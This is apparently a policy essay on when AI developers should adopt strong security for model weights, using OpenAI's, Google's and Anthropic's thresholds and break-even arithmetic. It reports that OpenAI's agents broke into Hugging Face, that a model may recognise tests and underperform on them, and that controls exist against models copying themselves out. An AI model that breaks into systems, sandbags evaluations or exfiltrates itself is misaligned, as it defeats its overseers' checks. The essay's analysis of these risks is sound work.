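Nobody can currently measure the multiplier well enough to use the lower half of this table. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, a range that includes the threshold and almost every row. An alert based on measured uplift can therefore come early enough for security measures that take weeks or a few months. A developer that needs a new building or a new kind of chip has to start earlier, based on a forecast.

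A company can add some security quickly if it is willing to stop work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it hardened its training systems. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements. A pause like this limits the damage from recognizing too late that a model has reached the threshold, but it does not protect existing weights while the security work is under way.

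The problem would also be smaller if a company had already secured its models well for other reasons. Google DeepMind says its security may often exceed the levels it recommends. If its weights were already at Level 3, it would matter little when Google declared the lower threshold crossed. Google would still have the much longer job of reaching Level 4 for the higher threshold, which covers full automation.

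### OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI relies more on tests. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported five evaluations of the model's ability to improve AI.

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and resolve real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast, correct kernels (low-level programs that carry out a chip's calculations) for OpenAI's own hardware |
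| NanoGPT | Reduce the time it takes to train a small language model to a set standard on one Nvidia H100 chip |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open-weight model's score on a benchmark, with one H100 chip and five hours |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine learning problems taken from public competitions |

The debugging test is the closest to everyday research. It uses 41 bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours to days to fix, and includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without being told what to look for. OpenAI chose debugging because bugs waste computing power and delay results. It also expects models to improve at debugging before other research skills, since debugging mostly involves searching through a lot of information and needs no new infrastructure.

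Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 bugs. This was a meaningful improvement on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. Astra did well on kernels and beat Sol at training a small model, though OpenAI notes that success at training a small model is little evidence of the ability to design and carry out a frontier training run. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not reach High in self-improvement.

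A set of 41 bugs measures a model's ability only roughly. If a model could fix 78% of all such bugs, its score on a random 41 of them would usually fall between about 65% and 90%. Astra fixed 32, which was too few, so the threshold was at least 33, and Astra may have missed it by one bug or by several.

This score is also hard to convert into a pace of research. If hard bugs take up 10% of a project's time and a model instantly fixes 78% of them, the project speeds up by a factor of about 1.08. If they take up half the time, the factor is about 1.6. OpenAI defines High as comparable to giving every researcher a strong mid-career assistant, and a debugging score is at best indirect evidence of that.

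The tests also have to be replaced over time. In December 2025 OpenAI used four to assess GPT-5.2's capacity for self-improvement. Nine months later it was still using only one of them, MLE-Bench, in a revised form. It had dropped OPQA, another of the four, because some of its problems proved impossible to solve under test conditions. A further test, Monorepo-Bench, was becoming too easy. Each replacement, even for a good reason, interrupts the record that a developer would need to predict when a model will reach the threshold.

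### The first released model to reach High

The next model to reach the threshold was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates it as High in self-improvement, 75 days after its predecessor fell short. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, is below the threshold. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it is "deploying externally" at this level, which leaves open whether it was already using an equally capable model internally.

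*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits OpenAI for "admitting this rather than dodging". That seems fair, because the judgment was OpenAI's to make. But OpenAI announced the rating at release, after its staff had already been using the model internally. By then, the weights had been worth stealing for some time to a thief interested in research uplift.

In this case the delay probably did little harm. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyberattacks and High for biological and chemical weapons, so its strictest safeguards applied regardless of how much the model could help with AI research. The other ratings effectively triggered those safeguards early. This works as long as models that are good at AI research are also good at hacking, but a developer that relied on it would not need an uplift threshold at all.

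Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. A model that knows it is being tested might behave differently than it does at work. If it does worse on research tasks in the test, OpenAI will conclude too late that it has reached the threshold. To avoid this, the company would have to look at what the model does in daily use, as Google proposes.

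### Why most of the code is not most of the progress

A company can use AI heavily in its daily work before its models reach these thresholds, so statements about that use can be misleading. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. Within days, it published its finding that Astra was not yet High. The two statements are compatible because an intern is some way below a mid-career engineer.

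The share of code that a model writes does not measure how much it speeds up a project. The project described at the beginning has four weeks of human work and six weeks of waiting for experiments. If half of the human work is programming and a model takes over 90% of it, the two weeks of programming shrink to one day. The project then takes 8.2 weeks instead of ten, which makes it 1.22 times as fast. If people spend half of the saved time checking the model's code, the project is only 1.10 times as fast.

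Even that may be too high, because code that takes almost no effort to write is often code that nobody would have bothered with before. If engineers go on writing 100 lines a day and a model adds 900 lines of charts, tests and one-off scripts, the model has written 90% of the code without saving the engineers any work. The extra code may be helpful, but the percentage doesn't show how helpful.

The measure also becomes less meaningful as it approaches 100%. A rise in the model's share from 90% to 99% looks small on a chart, but it cuts the share left for people by nine-tenths. A model could also speed up research a great deal without writing any code, by choosing better experiments.

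OpenAI's figure for agents has a similar weakness because it counts effort rather than results. If an agent's workday achieved as much as a person's, the human part of the same ten-week project would go about four times as fast and the whole project 1.43 times as fast. OpenAI also has a Recursive Self-Improvement Index, which measures how much models can contribute to building their successors. GPT-5.6 scored 16.2 points higher on it than GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, but a gain in points does not translate into months of progress either.

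These calculations do not prove that uplift is small. METR's central estimate implies that AI help multiplied Anthropic's progress by about 1.7 in a year, well above the result of the code calculation. Either AI is speeding up a lot of work besides programming, or waiting for experiments is less of a bottleneck than the example assumes.

METR's main finding, a doubling of Anthropic's pace in a year, almost exactly matches the threshold for dramatic acceleration in the company's 2025 policy, though METR used a different baseline and measure. The low end of METR's range would put Anthropic far below the threshold and the high end well above it. If an evaluator with privileged access cannot tell which side of the threshold a company is on, a rule that waits for clear proof will probably take effect late.

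### Calling it too early or too late

A developer that declares the threshold crossed too early spends money on protection it does not yet need and restricts its researchers unnecessarily. It can relax the access rules later, but it cannot recover what it spent on buildings and hardware. If it waits too long, its weights may be stolen, and it cannot get them back.

Suppose strict security costs one unit a month and prevents a theft that would otherwise have a 1% chance of happening each month. The theft would do 1,000 units of damage if the model is past the threshold and none if it is not. For a model past the threshold, the expected damage without strict security is therefore ten units a month, so security is worth having once the developer thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the model has crossed. If a theft would do only 150 units of damage, that chance would have to be above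 two-thirds. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that the case for an early trigger depends on how much harm a theft would do, and that the permanence of a leak is not enough to justify one.

A thief keeps stolen weights forever, but this permanence matters less for research uplift because the model's value for research fades within months. Stolen weights that help someone make a pathogen may stay dangerous for much longer. The lasting gain from stealing a research model is whatever the thief builds during the head start. That may be a few months of progress if the model only helps human researchers, but it could be far more if the model can do the research by itself. Deciding too late that a model has reached the threshold for full automation would therefore be a much worse mistake than deciding too late that it can help human researchers.

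A developer could make the decision in stages, building the slow parts early and switching on the full protection later, as planned in the draft standard for Level 5. It would use forecasts to decide when to begin construction and an alert threshold to decide when to restrict researchers' access. A false alarm would then mostly waste money, and would interfere with research only while the restrictions lasted.

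Companies still have a reason to be late in declaring that a model has reached the threshold. Nearly all the harm from an early declaration falls on the developer, which risks falling behind competitors that have not made one, while much of the harm from a late declaration would fall on other people. Google DeepMind admits that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and a threshold without a number allows plenty of it. Outsiders may not be able to check the result. Google aims to inform governments when a model past one of its thresholds poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but that commitment does not require it to tell anyone that a model has crossed a threshold if it believes it has dealt with the risk.

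## Whether the security required is worth its cost

The burden of strong security is a developer's main reason to delay declaring that a model has crossed an uplift threshold. Some measures only cost money, but the strictest also slow the developer's research, which reduces the lead that the security is meant to protect.

### What strong security costs

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that lost speed is a bigger burden on AI companies than spending on security staff and equipment. Some employees contribute less when access to the weights is restricted, and fewer people look at each research problem when a company splits up its secrets. Brundage thinks a 50% slowdown would be untenable for a company whose competitors were only months behind, but that most measures would slow it far less. Adopting every measure at once would still be very disruptive,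 so companies tighten security gradually.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 is the best public guide to the size of the delays. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, but it paused some of its training for two weeks, about 4% of a year, and on 18 August a significant number of other workloads were still waiting to move into more secure environments. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued.

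Closer monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing as running them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as a fifth of a computing cluster, which is too high because OpenAI does not monitor everything its chips do. If the monitored work took up a quarter of the research computing, monitoring would take about another 5%. On the earlier assumption that quadrupling research computing doubles the pace of progress, losing that 5% would slow research by about 2.5%. OpenAI introduced these measures mainly to contain its own models, so they are only a rough guide to how much stopping thieves would slow research.

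Going from Google's Level 2+ to Level 3 may not take up much research time. Google DeepMind says Level 2+ could involve, for example, background checks, a team that deals with insider risks, simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries and round-the-clock incident response. A security department would do most of this work, and researchers would hardly notice it. They would notice Level 3 more, because nobody could access the weights on their own. But as Brundage points out, almost all uses of a model, even by the company's own researchers, require no direct access to the weights. Most researchers would therefore seldom have to wait for approval.

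Level 5 would change daily work far more. On the machines that handle weights directly, the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues forbids interactive coding, in which a researcher runs a few lines at a time and decides what to try next from the results. Someone has to test and sign every program before it runs there. Experiments written by AI models can run elsewhere on the isolated network without full human review, so an automated researcher might lose less time than a person who studies the weights.

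Some research requires access to the weights, including mechanistic interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model. Researchers use it to look for misaligned aims, among other things, so strict security against theft could slow some safety research.

Under the draft, people can use the isolated network only from shielded rooms with no wireless devices and generally no windows. Anyone without the highest clearance needs a cleared escort at all times. A laboratory would have to get that clearance for most of its researchers or pay cleared staff to sit with them, and visiting researchers would be at least as hard to accommodate. Papers, datasets and code from outside would stay in a separate area until software had screened them for hidden attacks.

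The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says full-scale Level 5 facilities would require "tens of billions in funding". That probably includes chips and buildings that a developer would need anyway. For comparison, OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a Level 5 design that uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. The design is for running trained models, but AI research also involves training new ones.

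These costs could fall. Brundage compares weight security with single sign-on, which made work both safer and easier by letting people use one login for many services. He wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing similar tools. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon. A model that speeds up AI research should also speed up security engineering, so strong security may become cheaper to build just as a developer's models cross the uplift threshold.

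### Whether the level fits the thief

Google accepts Level 2+ security for a model that helps with biological weapons because it does not expect those who would gain most from the model to pose much of a threat at OC3, the class of major criminal groups and industrial spies.

The same reasoning leads to a different answer for research uplift, because the groups that would gain most are rival laboratories and states with their own chips and researchers. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, for example, warns that stolen models could speed up China's AI research and help it reach lasting technological parity with the United States. Level 3 should stop a rival company's spies but probably not a leading intelligence agency. If Google fears theft by states, it needs at least Level 4 by its own method of matching security levels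 to thieves.

Google's other reasons for accepting 2+ apply only partly to AI research. Automated defences may help against cyberattacks, but not against a rival that does research faster. Google argues that models that manipulate people would do harm slowly, which counts against costly security. A rival that catches up over many months also does harm slowly. But slow harm is easier to deal with only if somebody notices it, and a state that stole model weights would try to keep the theft secret.

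Google's remaining point is that the weights alone provide less of the speed-up than the whole system does. This is a reason to spend less on security overall, because any thief gains less, but it does not make the weights any harder for a state to steal. If a state could get half of the speed-up from stolen weights, Level 3 would still be poorly suited to protecting that half.

Even so, Level 3 may do some good against a state. A state that could have stolen poorly protected weights in a routine operation might have to assign a better team, and Level 4 might force it to use one of its few top-priority operations. Delay also helps. If Level 3 stretched a three-month operation to nine months, a rival six months behind would have built an equally good model before the theft succeeded. The stolen weights would then be of little use to it, unless it could steal a newer model in the same operation.

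### Whether research uplift calls for Level 5

Some people in the AI safety debate want far stronger protection than Google recommends. One view is that developers need Level 5 once AI makes AI research ten times as fast, and will soon afterwards need the same protection for their algorithmic secrets. On this view, they would also have to stop unauthorised use of the model inside the company, such as a foreign government secretly using the company's chips for weapons research.

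A tenfold speed-up could apply to overall progress or only to the researchers' own work. If overall progress is ten times as fast, the case for securing the weights against states is strong, because a theft could save a rival years of ordinary progress. If only the researchers' own work is ten times as fast, the ten-week project with four weeks of human work still takes 6.4 weeks, a speed-up of only about 1.6 times. Redwood Research estimates that a tenfold gain in people's work would more than double the pace of progress, but by Anthropic's estimate the pace would fall well short of doubling.

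Supporters of Level 5 accept that the case for it is weaker if factors other than labour limit progress, but they would still want it at a tenfold labour speed-up. Their argument from timing is stronger than their argument from the size of the speed-up. If Kokotajlo's estimated growth rate holds, programmers will take about five and a half months to go from ten times their old speed to twenty times, the point at which he expects AI to automate programming completely. The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to switch on Level 5 within six months, so a laboratory that waited for the tenfold mark and then took the full six months would have Level 5 in place slightly after that point.

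A sceptic with a background in formal security doubts that RAND's measures, or any others, could protect a file in daily use for two years against a state that made stealing it a top priority. The sceptic also thinks that no company would accept the isolation and supply-chain rules, and that it would be better to prepare for what happens after a theft. Brundage is more hopeful because people already protect cryptographic keys that are worth billions of dollars and that the rest of the internet relies on every day, though few of those who depend on such a key ever need to handle it. Weights are also huge, which makes them slow to copy. But a leading model runs on thousands of chips at once, while a key can sit inside one small, hardened device, so weights are probably harder to protect than the comparison suggests.

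### A break-even example

In the earlier hypothetical case, the leader makes 24 months of ordinary progress in a year and has a rival six months behind. If security slows the leader by 10%, it makes 21.6 months of progress and loses 2.4 months of its lead. If the rival steals the model and can build on it, the leader loses 12 months of its lead, six of them because of research uplift.

Security breaks even when the lead it is expected to save by preventing theft equals the lead lost to the slowdown. The slowdown loses 2.4 months of lead a year and a theft would lose 12 months, so security has to cut the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points, for example from 30% to 10%. If only the six months due to uplift count, it has to cut the chance by 40 points.

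| Slowdown from security | Lead given up in a year | Cut in the yearly chance of theft needed to break even | The same, counting only uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 months | 4 points | 8 points |
| 5% | 1.2 months | 10 points | 20 points |
| 10% | 2.4 months | 20 points | 40 points |
| 25% | 6 months | 50 points | 100 points |
| 50% | 12 months | 100 points | Never pays |

At the 50% slowdown that Brundage calls untenable, a leader would lose as much of its lead as it would from a theft that was sure to happen. The slowdown may be the most important figure in the table, because a developer can work on reducing it, whereas nobody knows the yearly chance of theft. On these figures, if that chance is only 15%, even perfect security is not worth a 10% slowdown.

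Even counting only uplift may overstate the benefit of security. The six-month figure is right only if the rival would otherwise have gone all year without a comparable model. If it would have built one after six months, uplift accounts for only three months of the loss, and security that causes a 10% slowdown would have to cut the chance of theft by 80 percentage points to be worthwhile.

In this example, faster research does not make it easier to justify security based on the whole loss from a theft. At five times the ordinary pace, a theft loses 30 months of lead instead of 12, but a 10% slowdown also sets research back six months instead of 2.4, so security must still reduce the chance of theft by 20 percentage points to be worthwhile. The match is exact only because of the figures chosen. Faster research does strengthen the case based on uplift alone, lowering the required reduction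 from 40 points to 25. At a multiplier of 1.2, uplift alone can never justify a 10% slowdown.

The same arithmetic applies to each step up in security, which helps explain how Level 3 could be the right choice even if states are the main thieves. Suppose Level 3 slows research by 2% and cuts the chance of theft from 40% to 30%. It delays research by half a month but saves 1.2 months on average. If moving to Level 4 slows research by another 10% and cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 15%, it delays research by 2.4 months and saves only 1.8. If better software halved that extra slowdown, Level 4 would also be worthwhile.

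### What the example leaves out

The example counts every month of lost lead as a loss, but some people would welcome the slowdown. Amodei thinks extra time before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, and anyone who agrees might see a slower leader as a benefit of security. However, a developer that slows down alone mostly lets its rivals get closer. The leading models would arrive slightly later, but rivals would have as much time as before to close a smaller gap.

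Security also prevents losses unrelated to a rival's research, such as tampering with the weights or the theft of a model that helps with weapons. If a developer needs Level 3 for one of those reasons anyway, also requiring it because of research uplift adds neither cost nor protection.

Some security measures would probably slow work mainly at the start, rather than by a steady 10%. A company might lose a month while it rebuilds its systems and then work at nearly its old speed. That month would matter a lot to a developer that cared only about this year, but much less to one that expected to protect several generations of models. Other measures, such as escorts and signed code, would keep taking time every day.

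Months of lead are also a poor measure of how bad an outcome is. Losing two months matters much more to a developer that planned to use the lead for safety testing than to one that planned to sell its model sooner. And a developer can reasonably give up more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of a catastrophic one. People who want strong security before full automation mostly rely on this argument, and the break-even figures can't show whether they are right.

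### When competitors protect less

Google says its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire field applies them. A thief who can steal an equally good model from a laboratory with weak security gains little by breaking into a better-protected one, so the better-protected laboratory's weights add little risk.

Suppose three companies have equally good models, and each has a 30% risk of losing its weights in a given year. If these risks are independent, a thief has a 66% chance of getting at least one of the models. If one company cuts its risk to 10%, the thief's chance falls to 56%. If all three do so, it falls to 27%.

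The company that acts alone has cut its own risk of theft by 20 percentage points, enough to break even at a 10% slowdown in the earlier example. But the theft of any of the three companies' models would shrink its lead over the thief, and the chance of such a theft has fallen by only 10 points. The thief might also try harder to steal from the other two companies. Acting together can also preserve more of the leader's lead. If the rival that might steal the model accepts the same security and also slows by 10%, the leader loses only 1.2 months of its lead over that rival instead of 2.4.

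Google's policy allows it to accept less than the recommended level of security if its security matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done so, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its safeguards, and judge that doing so will not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to prove that they are.

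Google applies this reasoning selectively. When it decides whether a model that helps with weapons is safe to release, it may consider whether other public models offer the same help. For models that help with machine learning research, it may consider other developers' security, but it does not list their models among its grounds for relaxing deployment safeguards. This distinction makes sense because Google gains less from securing its own weights when a competitor's security is weak, whereas its model is no safer if a competitor's model is also misaligned.

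Such clauses are reasonable for one company but risky for the industry as a whole. If four companies with equally capable models were at Levels 4, 3, 3 and 1, a clause like Google's could let the first three drop to Level 1 to match the fourth. A newcomer with worse security could then lower the standard again. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several of the twelve companies they studied measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

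OpenAI's conditions would prevent a complete collapse in security because OpenAI would have to keep its own security above that of the developer it is reacting to. But the conditions would be hard to meet for weight security. Developers do not publish which of RAND's security levels they have reached, so OpenAI would struggle to confirm that a competitor was less secure. It might also have to reveal details that would help an attacker in order to prove that its own protection was still better.

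Anthropic has made a similar argument about competition. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the company now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it considers bad for safety. It made Level 4 only a recommendation and dropped its promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but it did not lower its existing protections.

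### Why a developer might still act alone

The argument for matching competitors' lax security fails when a developer is clearly ahead. A thief cannot get a comparable model elsewhere, so the leader's own security determines whether the theft succeeds. The leader also has the most to lose. It may be the only company for which strong security is worthwhile without an agreement with competitors, though it also most fears losing time.

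Some of the benefits do not depend on competitors. Controls that stop a model from copying itout of the developer's systems work just as well when every other laboratory is careless. A developer that builds secure facilities early will also be ready sooner if its next model can automate research. At that point, waiting for others to act could be far more dangerous.

Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company adopts a measure, others find it harder to call that measure impractical. They scored twelve companies' published frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34% and the median was 18%, but a company that combined the best commitments from all twelve would have scored 54%. These scores measure what companies promise, so they don't show that one company could carry out every measure at an acceptable cost.

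Voluntary action is still likely to fall short because companies bear only part of the harm from a theft. IFP gives the example of a foreign state that hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war. The backdoor does not reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, asks governments to require frontier developers, hosting services and users to secure the systems they control. RAND has studied how nuclear, chemical and health-care regulators enforce security standards, to inform similar enforcement for AI.

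An American rule would apply to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not to Moonshot or Z.ai. This omission matters less while Chinese models trail by several months, because a thief who wants the best model cannot get it by stealing from a Chinese company. If Chinese models caught up, a purely American standard would protect much less.

### Other ways to decide which models to secure

A developer or government that wants strong security does not have to use research uplift as the trigger for it. The table compares this trigger with three alternatives.

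| Rule | What someone has to measure | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research uplift | How much the model speeds up AI research | Focuses on an ability that rival laboratories and states want | Good evidence may come too late |
| One standard for all frontier models | Whether the model is among the most capable | Developers can prepare without waiting for a threshold | Some models would get more protection than they need |
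| Overall capability | Test scores or the computing used in training | Easier to measure or forecast | May miss a model that is unusually good at AI research |
| Size of the lead | How far the model is ahead of those available elsewhere | Tracks much of what a thief would gain | The leader bears most of the cost |

A single security standard for all frontier models would be simplest. OpenAI already comes close, because it applies the same security controls to any model rated High in biology, cyberattacks or self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra reached at least that level in all three. If every developer kept its frontier models at Level 3, nobody would need to decide when research had become "substantially" faster, and the only remaining research threshold would be the one for full automation.

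The objection is that the required security could restrict access to models for little benefit. Brundage argues that not every AI system should be locked down, partly because people benefit from open ones. A standard that covered only the newest models would address much of this objection. It could stop applying to a model once an open-weight model was equally capable, which currently takes about three to seven months.

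A rule based on training compute lets a developer know before a training run starts whether the finished model will need strong security, which leaves more time to prepare than testing the finished model does. But unlike test scores, a fixed compute limit goes out of date as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as an estimate cited by RAND suggests, a developer can reach the same ability two years later with an eighth of the compute.

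Overall capability also matches the harm from theft better than research uplift does when that uplift is modest. In the break-even example, the thief gets half of the speed-up and can build on the stolen model. Over the year, the thief gains more from having a better model than from faster research only if the multiplier is below 2, or below 3 if the thief would have built a comparable model after six months anyway. Even a rough index of general ability measures the benefit of having a better model more closely than a count of bugs fixed or code written does.

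A rule based on the size of the lead would come closer still, and it would make marginal risk an explicit part of the standard instead of an exception that each company applies to itself. A developer six months ahead would need strong protection, while one whose model was no better than those available for free download would need very little. An independent evaluator would have to compare the models, because every developer would have a reason to understate its lead to reduce its security costs. The rule would also need an exception for full automation, since even a developer with a small lead could have a model that would let a thief do research without human researchers.
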